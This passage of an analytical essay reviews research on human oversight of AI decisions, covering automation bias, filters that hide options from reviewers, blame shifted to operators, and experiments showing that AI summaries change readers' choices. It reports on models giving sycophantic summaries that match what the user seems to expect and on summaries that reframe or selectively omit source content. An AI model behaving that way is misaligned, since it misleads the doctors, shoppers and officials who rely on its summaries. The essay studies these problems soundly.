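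Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning beat the control group by 12.2 percentage points. The gains from the single diagnosis (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) could be due to chance. The list did worst when GPT-4 was wrong. Radiologists who saw it gave GPT-4's wrong first choice as their answer in 63 per cent of cases where the model's explanation was sound and 80 per cent where it was not. With step-by-step reasoning, the figure was 30 per cent. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets doctors check the advice, while a list of five looks complete and discourages them from considering other diagnoses.

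Their figures support the warning about lists better than the praise of reasoning. Radiologists who saw a single diagnosis with hardly any explanation repeated GPT-4's mistakes 25 to 31 per cent of the time, about as often as those who could read its reasoning. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80 per cent of cases) than in the first diagnosis on its list (65 per cent), so the set of wrong cases differed between formats, and each set contained only four to seven cases. The advantage of the reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for the model's accuracy, but disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format.

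A more basic reason for caution is that a system's explanation may not match what the system did, and the same is true of a chat tool's answer about what it left out. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns that a persuasive explanation may make people trust an answer more, whether it is right or wrong.

Evidence from real consultations is scarcer and more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA. If doctors had been copying its assessments, their notes should have differed from those of doctors who worked without it. But a statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and there was no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying. However, the notes would also look similar if the doctors had ignored the chatbot, and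 the comparison does not show how they would treat a wrong assessment.

### The cost of ignoring good advice

People also reject advice that they should take. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American doctors to work on complex cases with or without GPT-4, alongside their usual reference sources. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The trial did not establish why the doctors benefited so little from the model. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or asked poor questions and never received those suggestions.

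The mammogram experiment shows the same pattern, although people usually cite it as evidence of the opposite. Even when the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave a different rating about one time in five. If the rates in the table hold across the 40 test mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists were right about 62 per cent of the time, while the suggestions were right 70 per cent of the time. These radiologists would have scored higher by copying every suggestion, including the 12 wrong ones. The very experienced radiologists, at about 71 per cent, did roughly as well as the system.

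Medical Economics reported in August 2026 that about three-quarters of studies on the subject find algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust and override an algorithm even after learning it is more accurate. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors. Where AI alone did better than people, adding a person to check its work made the results worse.

A general call for scepticism can therefore make decisions worse. Suppose a system is right for 95 patients out of 100, and a doctor who used to accept every answer becomes more suspicious. If the doctor corrects three of the five wrong answers but replaces six right ones with wrong ones, three more patients are misdiagnosed than before. Today's models are considerably stronger than GPT-4, so ignoring them probably does more harm than it did in these trials. Their mistakes are also rarer, which makes it harder for a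 suspicious doctor to know when to disagree.

### What this view recommends

The useful skill is telling good AI advice from bad, and people may not have it by default. In a teaching exercise described in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students did not reliably distinguish when AI had helped them from when it had misled them.

In the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch proposed some remedies. Systems could show the probability of each output, and hospitals could teach users how a system reaches its answers and make them feel accountable for their own decisions. The probabilities help only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 80 out of 100 answers marked "80 per cent" are right. Doctors could then focus their scepticism on the answers most likely to be wrong. In an encouraging early result, *Mitigating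 Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reported that accuracy ratings beside ChatGPT's advice raised doctors' scores by 7.6 points.

The case for training is less settled, because Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias. The kind of training may matter a lot. People can learn in a course that a system makes mistakes, but they may need to experience some of those mistakes to recognize others. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Pentagon's Defense Science Board recommended replacing routine drills with confusing exercises that included "unbriefed surprises". It also recommended giving operators more control over each engagement.

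All of these remedies assume that the person can see the right option or the evidence for it. That was true of the mammograms, which a more careful reader could look at again, but it is less true of a chart summary. Doubting every line of the summary would not show the reader the specialist's old letter about surgery, which the summary left out.

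## The view that options are removed before anyone judges them

A military commander can lose an option in the same way as the doctor whose summary left out surgery. Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command, made this argument in January 2026 by imagining a strike in which the aircraft have only minutes of fuel left. The screen is full of structures and heat signatures, the AI highlights one building, and the commander goes from choosing a target to approving one, which Talbert calls the "triage trap".

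Training in scepticism might help with automation bias, because the other plausible targets are still on the screen. In the triage trap, the commander sees only one target and can doubt it, but has nothing to compare it with. Talbert thinks military doctrine does not cover this problem, because it sets out who may decide and how they delegate but assumes that commanders can see their options.

Talbert acknowledges that the Patriot shootdowns were not a triage trap by this test, because the crews could see contrary evidence. Talbert's main current example, press reports about Israel's Lavender targeting system, is harder to classify. Talbert writes that the alternatives either never reached the reviewers or were present only nominally because the reviewers had so little time. These are different problems, since more time would help only a reviewer who can see the alternatives.

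In a clearer example, from a training exercise, Talbert was on the team playing the enemy, which used an AI system to watch hotel cameras for a member of the other team. That person left by a side exit with head lowered and in a simple disguise. The system did not recognise the posture, so it ranked that camera's footage below footage with more confident matches. When a sensor outside the system suggested that the person had left, an analyst rewound the recording and recognised an uneven walk. The analyst judged the footage correctly once it was on the screen, but saw it only because the team still had the recording and the sensor had given a reason to look. Talbert offers the story as an illustration, and one anecdote can't establish how often this happens.

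### Power over what comes up for decision

Political scientists had a similar argument in the early 1960s about who ran American cities. Robert Dahl studied New Haven, Connecticut, by examining who got their way on redevelopment, schools and party nominations. Different people were influential on each issue, so he concluded that no single group ran the city. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied that this method misses a second kind of power, which people have when they can sustain values and rules of procedure that keep an issue from coming up at all. When people use this power most successfully, an observer cannot connect it with any particular decision.

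Dahl studied a citizens' commission that neither proposed nor vetoed anything during the period he examined, and he took this as evidence that it had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz answered that the commission might have been so powerful that the mayor never proposed anything it would dislike. Similarly, a reviewer who never rejects an AI system's recommendations may be approving them without scrutiny, but the same record would result if the developers had tuned the system on the reviewer's past refusals until it offered only what that person would accept.

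Bachrach and Baratz also thought that people could dominate others without knowing it, which makes their idea easier to apply to software. An engineer who caps a summary at 30 notes is probably thinking about cost or speed and isn't trying to stop a doctor from considering surgery, but the doctor still has fewer options to choose from.

Bachrach and Baratz came to call an issue kept off the agenda a "nondecision". Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the idea was suggestive but not a useful analytic tool, partly because it did not separate covert control from a more general bias in how a community works. The objection is serious in politics, where nobody can list every issue that never came up. Researchers can still look for indirect evidence. Finger (2019), in *Interest Group Influence and the Two Faces of Power*, found that among American teachers' unions, measures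 of a union's ability to set the agenda tracked policy outcomes more closely than measures of its engagement with legislators.

Software filters are often easier to study than city politics. If a system forwards 40 of 200 job applications, the employer usually still has the other 160, and someone can read them. This check is possible only if the options existed before the filtering. When software generates the options itself, such as three routes for a convoy, there may be no rejected routes to inspect.

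In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Eugene Yu Ji (2026), a researcher at the University of Waterloo, extends the worry to cases where people seem to have plenty of options. Ji borrows the word "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for a choice that transforms a person's life, cannot be undone and leaves the person aware of the life not taken. The illusion arises when a person appears to make such a choice, but an AI system has already shaped which futures look realistic or desirable.

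Ji traces part of this to the categories institutions build into their systems, which turn need into a predicted cost or merit into a score. For example, a health programme that ranks patients by expected cost will tend to leave out a sick person who seldom sees a doctor, and staff who review the list will find nothing wrong with the names on it. But Ji is mainly concerned with people making choices about their own lives, such as a student choosing a degree, rather than with officials who approve cases. Ji also offers no measurements. The illusion can arise even when people have many options and feel no pressure, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. Debnam's objection therefore seems to apply better to Ji than to Talbert, whose missing targets someone could in principle count.

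### Two hundred cases

A filter limits how many important cases a reviewer can find. Suppose an office receives 200 cases, of which 20 matter. A filter forwards 40 cases, including 80 per cent of those that matter, or 16. A reviewer who spots 90 per cent of the 16 finds 14.4 on average. A perfect reviewer would find all 16 but still miss the four that the filter removed.

In general, the share found is the filter's catch rate multiplied by the reviewer's:

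share found = f × r = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

Since r cannot be more than 1, the share found cannot exceed f. Each further step of preparation multiplies that share by another fraction. If software collects records, filters them and then summarises them, and each step keeps 90 per cent of what matters, only about 73 per cent reaches the person, who may then miss some of it.

An office that checks only its reviewers will overestimate the share of important cases it catches. Auditors who recheck the 40 forwarded cases will find that the reviewer caught 90 per cent of the important ones, although the office as a whole caught only 72 per cent. To detect this gap, they have to read some of the 160 rejected cases, only four of which are important. Even if they read 40 of these at random, they have about a three in ten chance of finding none of the four.

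Without the filter, someone has to read all 200 cases. A hurried reader who spots 60 per cent of the important ones finds 12, fewer than the 14.4 that the filter and reviewer find together. An unaided reader would have to spot more than 72 per cent to do better. The reviewer would plausibly spot a larger share than the hurried reader, because reading 40 cases instead of 200 leaves five times as long for each, and because important cases are less rare, at 16 in 40 instead of one in ten. But an unhurried reader who spots 90 per cent of the important cases among all 200 finds 18, while a reviewer using the filter can find at most 16. The disagreement is therefore largely about what people would do without the software.

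The totals also treat the 20 important cases as interchangeable, although the cases a filter misses tend to be alike. If the four missing cases are all applicants with foreign qualifications, the filter has excluded that whole group, but the 80 per cent catch rate does not show this.

The catch rate can also fall when opponents learn how a filter works. Talbert cites reports of Chinese army exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoys drew strikes away from real weapons, and the opposing force lost about half its strength. If decoys cut the filter's catch rate from 80 to 50 per cent, the reviewer who spots 90 per cent of the important cases the filter passes on finds nine. The hurried reader still finds 12, provided the decoys don't also fool people.

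*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) provides the best experimental evidence in favour of narrowing. In the experiment, 1,600 people played a game about a forest fire on a grid of 100 squares, choosing one burning square to extinguish at each step. An AI agent scored the burning squares, and players could choose only from those with scores close enough to the best one. The researchers varied how close a score had to be. At the best setting, the AI removed mostly bad options, and players did about 30 per cent better than people with a free choice and about 2 per cent better than the AI alone.

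Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that this was a single toy game. It also had two advantages that many real systems lack. Every game ended with a known score, which hiring rarely provides, so the researchers could find the best setting. The forbidden squares also stayed on the screen in a faded colour, so players knew what the system had ruled out. The experiment supports narrowing options openly, but it did not test Talbert's case, in which options disappear without notice.

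Long lists have drawbacks too. *Shortlisting* (2026), a paper on choosing which options go to a vote, warns that too many choices burden people and may keep them from discovering what they prefer. Some systems don't have to choose between a long list and a filter. In the Swedish mammography trial, for example, a radiologist still looked at every scan, so the software did not remove any from consideration.

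### When people rule out an option themselves

People may also give up an option that is still in front of them. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports a study of this in which 1,305 people faced a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A held one dollar, and box B held either three dollars or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only box B.

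The researchers told participants that an AI system had already predicted their choice. Box B held three dollars if the system had predicted that they would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. Their choice could not change the contents, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more than taking only box B.

In the first study, 41 of 100 people took only box B when they falsely believed that an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel determined the contents. In a second study of 601 people, 42 to 45 per cent did so with the supposed AI and 15 per cent with a random device.

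Giving up the dollar isn't necessarily foolish, and some philosophers defend it. If the predictor is reliable, people who take only box B will usually find three dollars in it. On this reasoning, if the predictor is right with probability p whichever choice a person makes, the expected payoff is 3p dollars for taking only box B and p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 3p, for taking both. Taking only box B is then better if p is above two-thirds. Participants in the second study put the AI's accuracy at about 62 per cent on average, slightly below that threshold. Those who took one box and those who took both also gave similar estimates, so faith in the AI's accuracy does not fully explain the result.

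Failure weakened the effect but did not remove it. In a later study, the supposed AI predicted "both boxes" in every round for half of the participants, so their box B was always empty. In the fifth round, 31 per cent of that group still took only box B.

These results apply only loosely to institutions. The participants were choosing for themselves, with small sums at stake, and could see both options throughout. An official usually works with a prediction about someone else. The participants most closely resemble the people a system judges, as in one of the third study's hypothetical scenarios. A company has interviewed a job-seeker and uses AI to predict whether candidates will interview elsewhere. It makes offers only to those it expects to stop looking. Its decision is already final, and the participant has to say whether they would accept an interview with a second company.

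Across three situations of this kind, people gave up the extra option in 27 per cent of cases when given an AI prediction and 11 per cent when given no prediction. If real applicants behave this way, some will withdraw before their applications reach any filter, and auditors won't find them among the 160 rejected cases. However, AI may not be the main cause, since people gave up the option in 37 per cent of cases when the prediction came from a human expert.

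### The approval and the blame

Talbert blames the triage trap more on institutions that reward speed over deliberation than on the software. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, makes a harsher argument about civilian government. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he reviews 41 such policies and finds two flaws. First, people mostly can't do the checking the policies expect of them. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green says one simple reason is that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule. Second, a rule requiring human approval can make a flawed tool seem acceptable.

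When critics call a government risk score inaccurate, the agency can reply that the score only advises and that a person decides. If a court or legislature accepts this, the agency may never have to show that the score works. In the Loomis case, one of Green's examples, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing, partly because they kept the discretion to disregard it. If a tool causes harm, the agency can blame the person who approved its output. Green gives the example of a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a facial recognition match, where the blame shifted to front-line staff. Green proposes that agencies first produce evidence that a tool is appropriate and that the planned oversight works, and then submit both to public review.

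Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, make a similar complaint about the phrase "human in the loop", which they compare to greenwashing. They note that some European data protection rights cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an institution can have a legal reason to add a person even if that person changes nothing. They also cite a review of more than 100 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. This is a demanding comparison, because an expert using a poor tool may do better than the tool alone and still do worse than they would without it. The finding still undermines the assumption that adding a person always makes a system safer.

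Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) names this shift of blame after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when a system fails, although they had little control over it. Blaming the nearest operator protects the technology's reputation. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to a nurse who is blamed for not catching a medical chatbot's recommendation of unsuitable drugs.

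One of Elish's cases, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, also involved missing information. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator tank. The automated system had the reading, but the operators had to infer the level from a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the remaining backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor. The commission also recommended more attention to how people interact with such controls. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but they were acting on what the designers had chosen to show them.

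An experiment suggests that people may accept this kind of blame themselves. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency showed six possible actions, and a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of them available. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. People with only one available action felt less responsible than the other participants. But people with two felt about as responsible as people with six, although none of them could have prevented that crash.

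An institution could therefore keep its approvers feeling responsible by leaving them a second option that no sensible person would choose. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". They also found that narrowing the options improved accuracy only when one action was left, which meant the software had in effect made the decision. The participants were not trained overseers and faced no real consequences, so professionals might react differently.

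### Approvers who refuse

Green reports evidence that some approvers do refuse. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of possible child abuse and neglect overrode many of a system's erroneous risk scores. Judges often depart from risk scores too, although Green finds that they usually make matters worse. Refusal was much rarer in the drone experiment, where participants rejected every action in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. They had little reason to reject them all, because doing so would not have saved the drone.

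The value of rejecting an AI's output depends on what the person can do next. A child welfare worker who distrusts a low score can still recommend an investigation, because the case is already on the worker's desk. But a recruiter who turns down all 40 forwarded applications still hasn't seen the other 160. To see them, the recruiter needs permission to reopen the search and some reason to think it worthwhile.

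The formula can include such second routes. If s is the share of removed cases that the reviewer recovers in some other way, the share found becomes:

share found = f × r + (1 − f) × s

If the reviewer recovers two of the four missing cases, the expected total rises from 14.4 to 16.4, slightly more than a perfect reviewer could find among the forwarded cases. The filter's catch rate is a strict upper limit only for someone who has no other source of information. The analyst in Talbert's exercise had another sensor, and a doctor may hear from the patient about the old suggestion of surgery, but an official who approves a list of strangers' names may have no information beyond the list.

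Blame does not always fall on the nearest operator. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The cause was a software error the technicians could not have seen, and by the time the press reported the accidents, months of inquiry had already placed the fault with the manufacturer. Elish also notes that automation has made flying much safer, even though courts still hold pilots responsible for aircraft that software controls most of the time. An institution can therefore be right to use a tool and still blame the wrong person when the tool fails.

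## Do AI summaries change what readers decide?

A summary leaves out most of the text of a case, whereas a filter removes whole cases, such as job applications or camera footage. Someone who reads only the summary may decide differently from someone who has read everything, even if every sentence in the summary is true.

### One record, two accurate summaries

Take an invented patient, a 78-year-old woman whose doctor has to decide whether to prescribe an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots but makes bleeding more dangerous. Her record has six entries:

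- In March a routine check found atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of a stroke.
- She takes tablets for high blood pressure.
- She fell twice in the past year, once over a rug and once for no known reason.
- In 2019 she had a stomach bleed while taking ibuprofen. The hospital thought ibuprofen was probably the cause, and she has not taken it since.
- In April her daughter said she was becoming more forgetful. A short memory test that day was normal.
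- A stroke disabled her sister, and she badly wants to avoid one.

One summary might read: "New atrial fibrillation and high blood pressure, no anticoagulant. Sister disabled by stroke; patient keen to avoid one. Single stomach bleed in 2019 while on ibuprofen, since stopped." A doctor with only a few minutes would probably prescribe an anticoagulant.

Another summary might read: "Two falls in the past year, one unexplained. Previous stomach bleed. Increasing forgetfulness reported. Has atrial fibrillation, no anticoagulant." After reading this one, the doctor would be more likely to look into the falls and memory problems and leave the prescription for later.

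Neither summary contains a false sentence, but the stroke summary omits the falls and the falls summary omits the normal memory test. Order matters too, because whichever danger comes first looks like the problem to solve. The word "single" makes the bleed sound minor. The hospital's "probably" is also missing, so a reader can easily conclude that ibuprofen caused the bleed and that the danger has passed. In the falls summary, "forgetfulness reported" makes a daughter's remark read like something a clinician observed.

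Shah and colleagues' method at Stanford, which checks each statement in a summary against the record, would find no errors in either version.

Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan raised the problem for medicine in a January 2024 opinion article in the journal JAMA. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2024) reports their concern that software summarising clinical notes lacked oversight from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Summaries of the same record can vary, and DistilINFO's *Safeguarding Generative AI for Responsible EHR Data Summarization* (2024) describes Goodman's worry that this variation affects how clinicians interpret a case.

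Goodman also warned about sycophancy, a model's tendency to lean towards what the user seems to expect. A doctor who asks about this patient's risk of bleeding may get something close to the falls summary, while a colleague who asks about her risk of stroke may get the other one. Each summary would then make the doctor's first guess look like evidence from the chart. According to EHRIntelligence, Goodman wanted standards that test for sycophancy and small but clinically important errors, as well as accuracy. She also wanted clinical tests of benefits and harms before the tools became widely available, and clearer FDA criteria for tools that let clinicians ask open-ended questions.

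### How often summaries change the tone

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California San Diego, measures the problem Goodman and colleagues raised. The researchers had six language models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the broadcasters NPR and CNN. On average, 26.42 per cent of summaries changed the framing of the source and 10.12 per cent gave extra emphasis to its early part.

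To measure framing, the researchers had another model, GPT-4o-mini, label every source and every summary as positive, negative or neutral. They counted a change whenever the two labels differed:

framing change = summaries with a different label from their source ÷ all summaries

To measure early emphasis, they cut each source into three equal parts. Software then scored how close the summary's meaning was to each part, with 1 as the highest score. A summary counted as biased towards the beginning if:

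similarity to the beginning > similarity to the middle + 0.05

The table gives the results for each model. A label such as 8B means the model has eight billion parameters, the values it learns in training.

| Model | Released | Framing changed, reviews | Framing changed, interviews | Early emphasis, reviews | Early emphasis, interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
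| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 2024 | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2024 | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2025 | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2025 | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |

All six models are old or small by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about the strongest models now in use. They also give no reason to assume that newer models do better, since the two from 2025 changed the framing of interviews far more often than the four older ones and put more emphasis on text near the start of both kinds of source.

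The framing figure probably includes a lot of noise. On a sample of 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the customers' star ratings 92 per cent of the time. If its mistakes on a review and on its summary were unrelated, the two labels would differ in about 15 per cent of cases even if every summary kept the tone perfectly. That is roughly the rate for three of the models on reviews. The mistakes are probably related, since a mixed review is hard to label at any length, so the noise should be lower than 15 per cent, though not zero.

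A change in sentiment label may also be harmless. In the researchers' example, a customer praises a Samsung tablet for its apps and price, then complains about its storage and battery and decides to return it. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary is mostly about the complaints and mentions the return. The researchers count this as a shift from neutral to negative, but many shoppers would call it a fair summary.

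One of the paper's peer reviewers similarly objected that choosing what to emphasise can be "reasonable editorial judgment", and noted that the study had no human summaries for comparison. Alessa and colleagues agreed that they had not established whether models were worse than people, but replied that nobody could hire people to write summaries on this scale, so the relevant question was whether the models' changes were acceptable. That is a fair answer for a shopping site, but a hospital has more reason to want the comparison because doctors already write summaries for each other.

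News coverage often quotes the study's finding that models hallucinated about 60 per cent of the time. That figure comes from a separate task, in which models judged whether news items from after their training were true, and does not measure errors in summaries.

### What shoppers did with the changed summaries

To test whether framing affects decisions, researchers chose reviews that a model had changed from neutral or negative to positive when summarising them. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either the original reviews or the AI summaries for products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that summary readers said they would buy the product in 83.7 per cent of cases, compared with 52.3 per cent for review readers. Summary readers were also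 willing to pay 4.5 per cent more for the same product.

The paper describes this as people being 32 per cent more likely to buy, but the gap is about 31 percentage points, which means that people chose the product 60 per cent more often. The effect is large, but the researchers picked these summaries because they had changed the tone so much. They also compared them with the full review rather than with a short summary that kept its tone, so part of the effect may come from brevity.

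The paper's earlier version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), reports that only about 4 per cent of the four older models' review summaries made a neutral or negative review sound positive. If each of those summaries had the full effect and the others had none, the average effect across all reviews would be just over one percentage point.

ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* reports that the models tend to lean positive, but the breakdown does not support this. For all four models, the most common change in reviews was from positive to neutral. A low average can still hide serious harm to individuals. For example, a hospital would have reason to worry if its summaries were misleading for one patient in 25.

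### Eighteen attempts at a fix

The San Diego team tested 18 methods for reducing these problems on three of the older models, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3-mini. Fifteen of the methods were for summaries and three were for the news task. No method worked for every model and every problem.

The simplest of the 15 methods was a prompt that told the model to be an unbiased summariser, keep the original tone and cover every part of the text. On reviews, it reduced Phi-3-mini's rate of framing change from 34.5 to 25.5 per cent but raised Llama 3.2's from 14.9 to 24.0 per cent. All 15 methods lowered the rate for Phi-3-mini on reviews and raised it for Llama 3.2. A hospital or company that finds a good prompt for one model therefore can't assume it will work after the next upgrade.

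For Llama 3 8B, the method that best reduced framing changes in review summaries made the model less likely to use negative words. It lowered the rate of framing changes only from 14.5 to 13.6 per cent, while the rate of overemphasis on the start of the text rose from 7.0 to 18.4 per cent. The method is also an odd choice, because a faithful summary of a bad review needs negative words. In summaries of clinical records, a similar method might leave out alarming language that the doctor needs to see.

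Another method summarised the beginning, middle and end separately and gave each about a third of the summary's length. This made Llama 3 8B's summaries of reviews more similar to their sources overall, raising the average score from 0.843 to 0.910, but the share with early emphasis doubled to 15.1 per cent. The measure may partly explain this increase. More summaries crossed the fixed threshold of 0.05, which Alessa and colleagues describe as a simple rule of thumb, but the average gap between the beginning and the middle rose only from 0.018 to 0.021.

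Only one method reduced early emphasis, and only for Phi-3-mini on reviews, from 5.4 to 4.2 per cent. This method adjusts how randomly the model chooses words as the text proceeds.

On the news task, asking models to state whether their confidence was high or low worked best. The share of recent news items for which Phi-3-mini correctly judged both the true and the false version rose from 8 to 29 per cent, but Llama 3 8B's share fell from 21 to 19 per cent.

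### The same search results with a different summary

The purchase experiment compared a summary with the review it replaced. On a search page, the summary appears with its sources, so a reader who distrusts it can look further down. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested whether having the sources on the same page keeps the summary from swaying readers.

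The researchers showed 2,004 American adults a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had 12 results in random order: four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. Some participants saw only the results. The others also saw a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, either at the top of the page or in the middle. The researchers had told the model to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms, using only the headlines and snippets on the page.

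Participants then rated the product or practice on a six-point scale. Those who saw a summary of benefits rated it 0.38 points higher than the group without a summary, and those who saw a summary of harms rated it 0.40 points lower. The two summary groups saw the same 12 results, yet their ratings differed by almost 0.8 points. The summaries added no information to those results, so extra information can't explain the gap. People also spent about as long on the page with a summary as without one.

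Summaries of harms also affected what people said they would do and which policies they supported, by about a third of a point each. Summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either. The position of a summary mattered less than whether people saw one at all. A summary at the top affected attitudes more than one in the middle, but had no significant extra effect on intentions or policy views.

People who knew little about the topic were more open to summaries of benefits, but familiarity mattered less for summaries of harms. People who trusted AI in general were also easier to persuade on several measures.

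These shifts are modest, and the summaries were deliberately one-sided, which a search company would presumably try to avoid. Participants could not click on the results, and the median session lasted four and a half minutes. The experiment is still good evidence that keeping the sources in view does not cancel the effect of a summary's framing. The contrary evidence was on the same page, so this is closer to the excessive trust that human-factors specialists worry about than to Talbert's triage trap.

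### Summaries that people ranked as less helpful

In *First Impressions* (September 2026), Wang, Goyal and colleagues at the University of Illinois studied whether the order in which people read an AI summary and customer reviews affects how they judge a product. They asked 278 people to imagine buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. Participants first read the seller's description. Half then saw an AI summary followed by four customer reviews, and the other half saw the reviews first. After each step, they rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales.

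The researchers edited real Amazon summaries by hand to make a positive and a negative version of each. For example, they changed "easy to set up" to "hard to set up", so that both versions covered the same features. Reviews could also be positive or negative, and sometimes contradicted the summaries.

On average, a summary moved people's opinion of a product by 0.64 points in the summary's direction. The shift was about 0.9 points when the summary came before the reviews and 0.4 when it came after them. Negative summaries had a much larger effect than positive ones. When the summary came first, negative ones moved opinions by around 1.5 points and positive ones by 0.3. The seller's description may explain part of this difference, because it could have given many people a good opinion of the product already, leaving little room for improvement.

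Reviews had about the same influence in either position. When they contradicted the summary, people moved more towards the reviews. The anchoring was therefore reversible if people went on to read the reviews themselves.

After each product, participants ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by how helpful they had been. They usually put the reviews first, and ranked the summary above them only 16 per cent of the time. But in about 28 per cent of cases, the summary had changed their rating more than the reviews had, and they still ranked the reviews as more helpful. Wang and colleagues call this unrecognised reliance. They doubt that making people more sceptical of AI would help, because the participants were already sceptical.

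The study does not quite show that summaries swayed people who found them useless. Participants had to rank three sources, so those who put the summary last may still have found it helpful. The measure of influence is also biased toward whichever source comes first. For example, a buyer might lower their rating of a camera after reading in a summary that it is unreliable, then leave the rating unchanged when the reviews agree. The buyer could still reasonably call the reviews more helpful, because they provided the evidence for a claim the buyer had only provisionally accepted.

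### Summaries in front of real car buyers

*When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, reports a field experiment with 152,634 users of an Asian car-sales website, where the average car cost about 62,000 dollars. Unlike participants who rate imaginary purchases, these users could spend real money. Between November 2024 and August 2025, the site randomly showed them either no summary of customer reviews or one of six kinds. Three kinds gave strengths and weaknesses, and three gave only strengths. In each set of three, one had an AI label, one had a label crediting a human editor, and one had no label.

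A balanced summary without a label changed very little. Shoppers requested a dealer appointment for 2.51 per cent of the cars they looked at, compared with 2.49 per cent without a summary. Removing the weaknesses from the summary raised the figure to 2.70 per cent. Purchases also rose, from 70 to 85, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The AI label had a larger effect. On balanced summaries, it raised appointments to 2.97 per cent but cut purchases from 70 to 38, though the size of the drop is uncertain because there were so few purchases. Choi and colleagues think shoppers believed an AI had processed many reviews, which made both the strengths and the weaknesses more credible. They suggest that the strengths persuaded shoppers to visit a dealer, and the weaknesses worried them when they had to pay. The researchers did not observe shoppers' reasons directly.

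They warn regulators that compulsory AI labels may backfire. That conclusion follows if the aim is to sell cars. Whether the labels harm buyers depends on whether the cars they turned down would have suited them, which the sales figures don't measure.

The experiment tempers the San Diego result. Its participants were making expensive decisions, and a balanced summary barely affected them, while a one-sided summary had a small effect on the first step. The danger probably comes more from summaries that distort their source than from summaries in general.

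### What hospitals and governments measure

Institutions test their summary tools mainly for accuracy, quality and time saved, and far less often for whether they change decisions. For example, *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) examined 100 hospital stays at the University of California, San Francisco. Twenty-two senior physicians compared a doctor's summary of each stay with a language model's, without knowing which was which.

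The physicians rated the two about equally for overall quality. The model's accounts were more concise and coherent but less comprehensive and more likely to contain errors, though the physicians judged the potential for harm to be low. This is encouraging for hospitals that want to save doctors' time, but the physicians were grading the summaries, not using them to treat anyone. A reviewer might rate both anticoagulant summaries highly for accuracy and brevity without noticing that they lead to different prescriptions.

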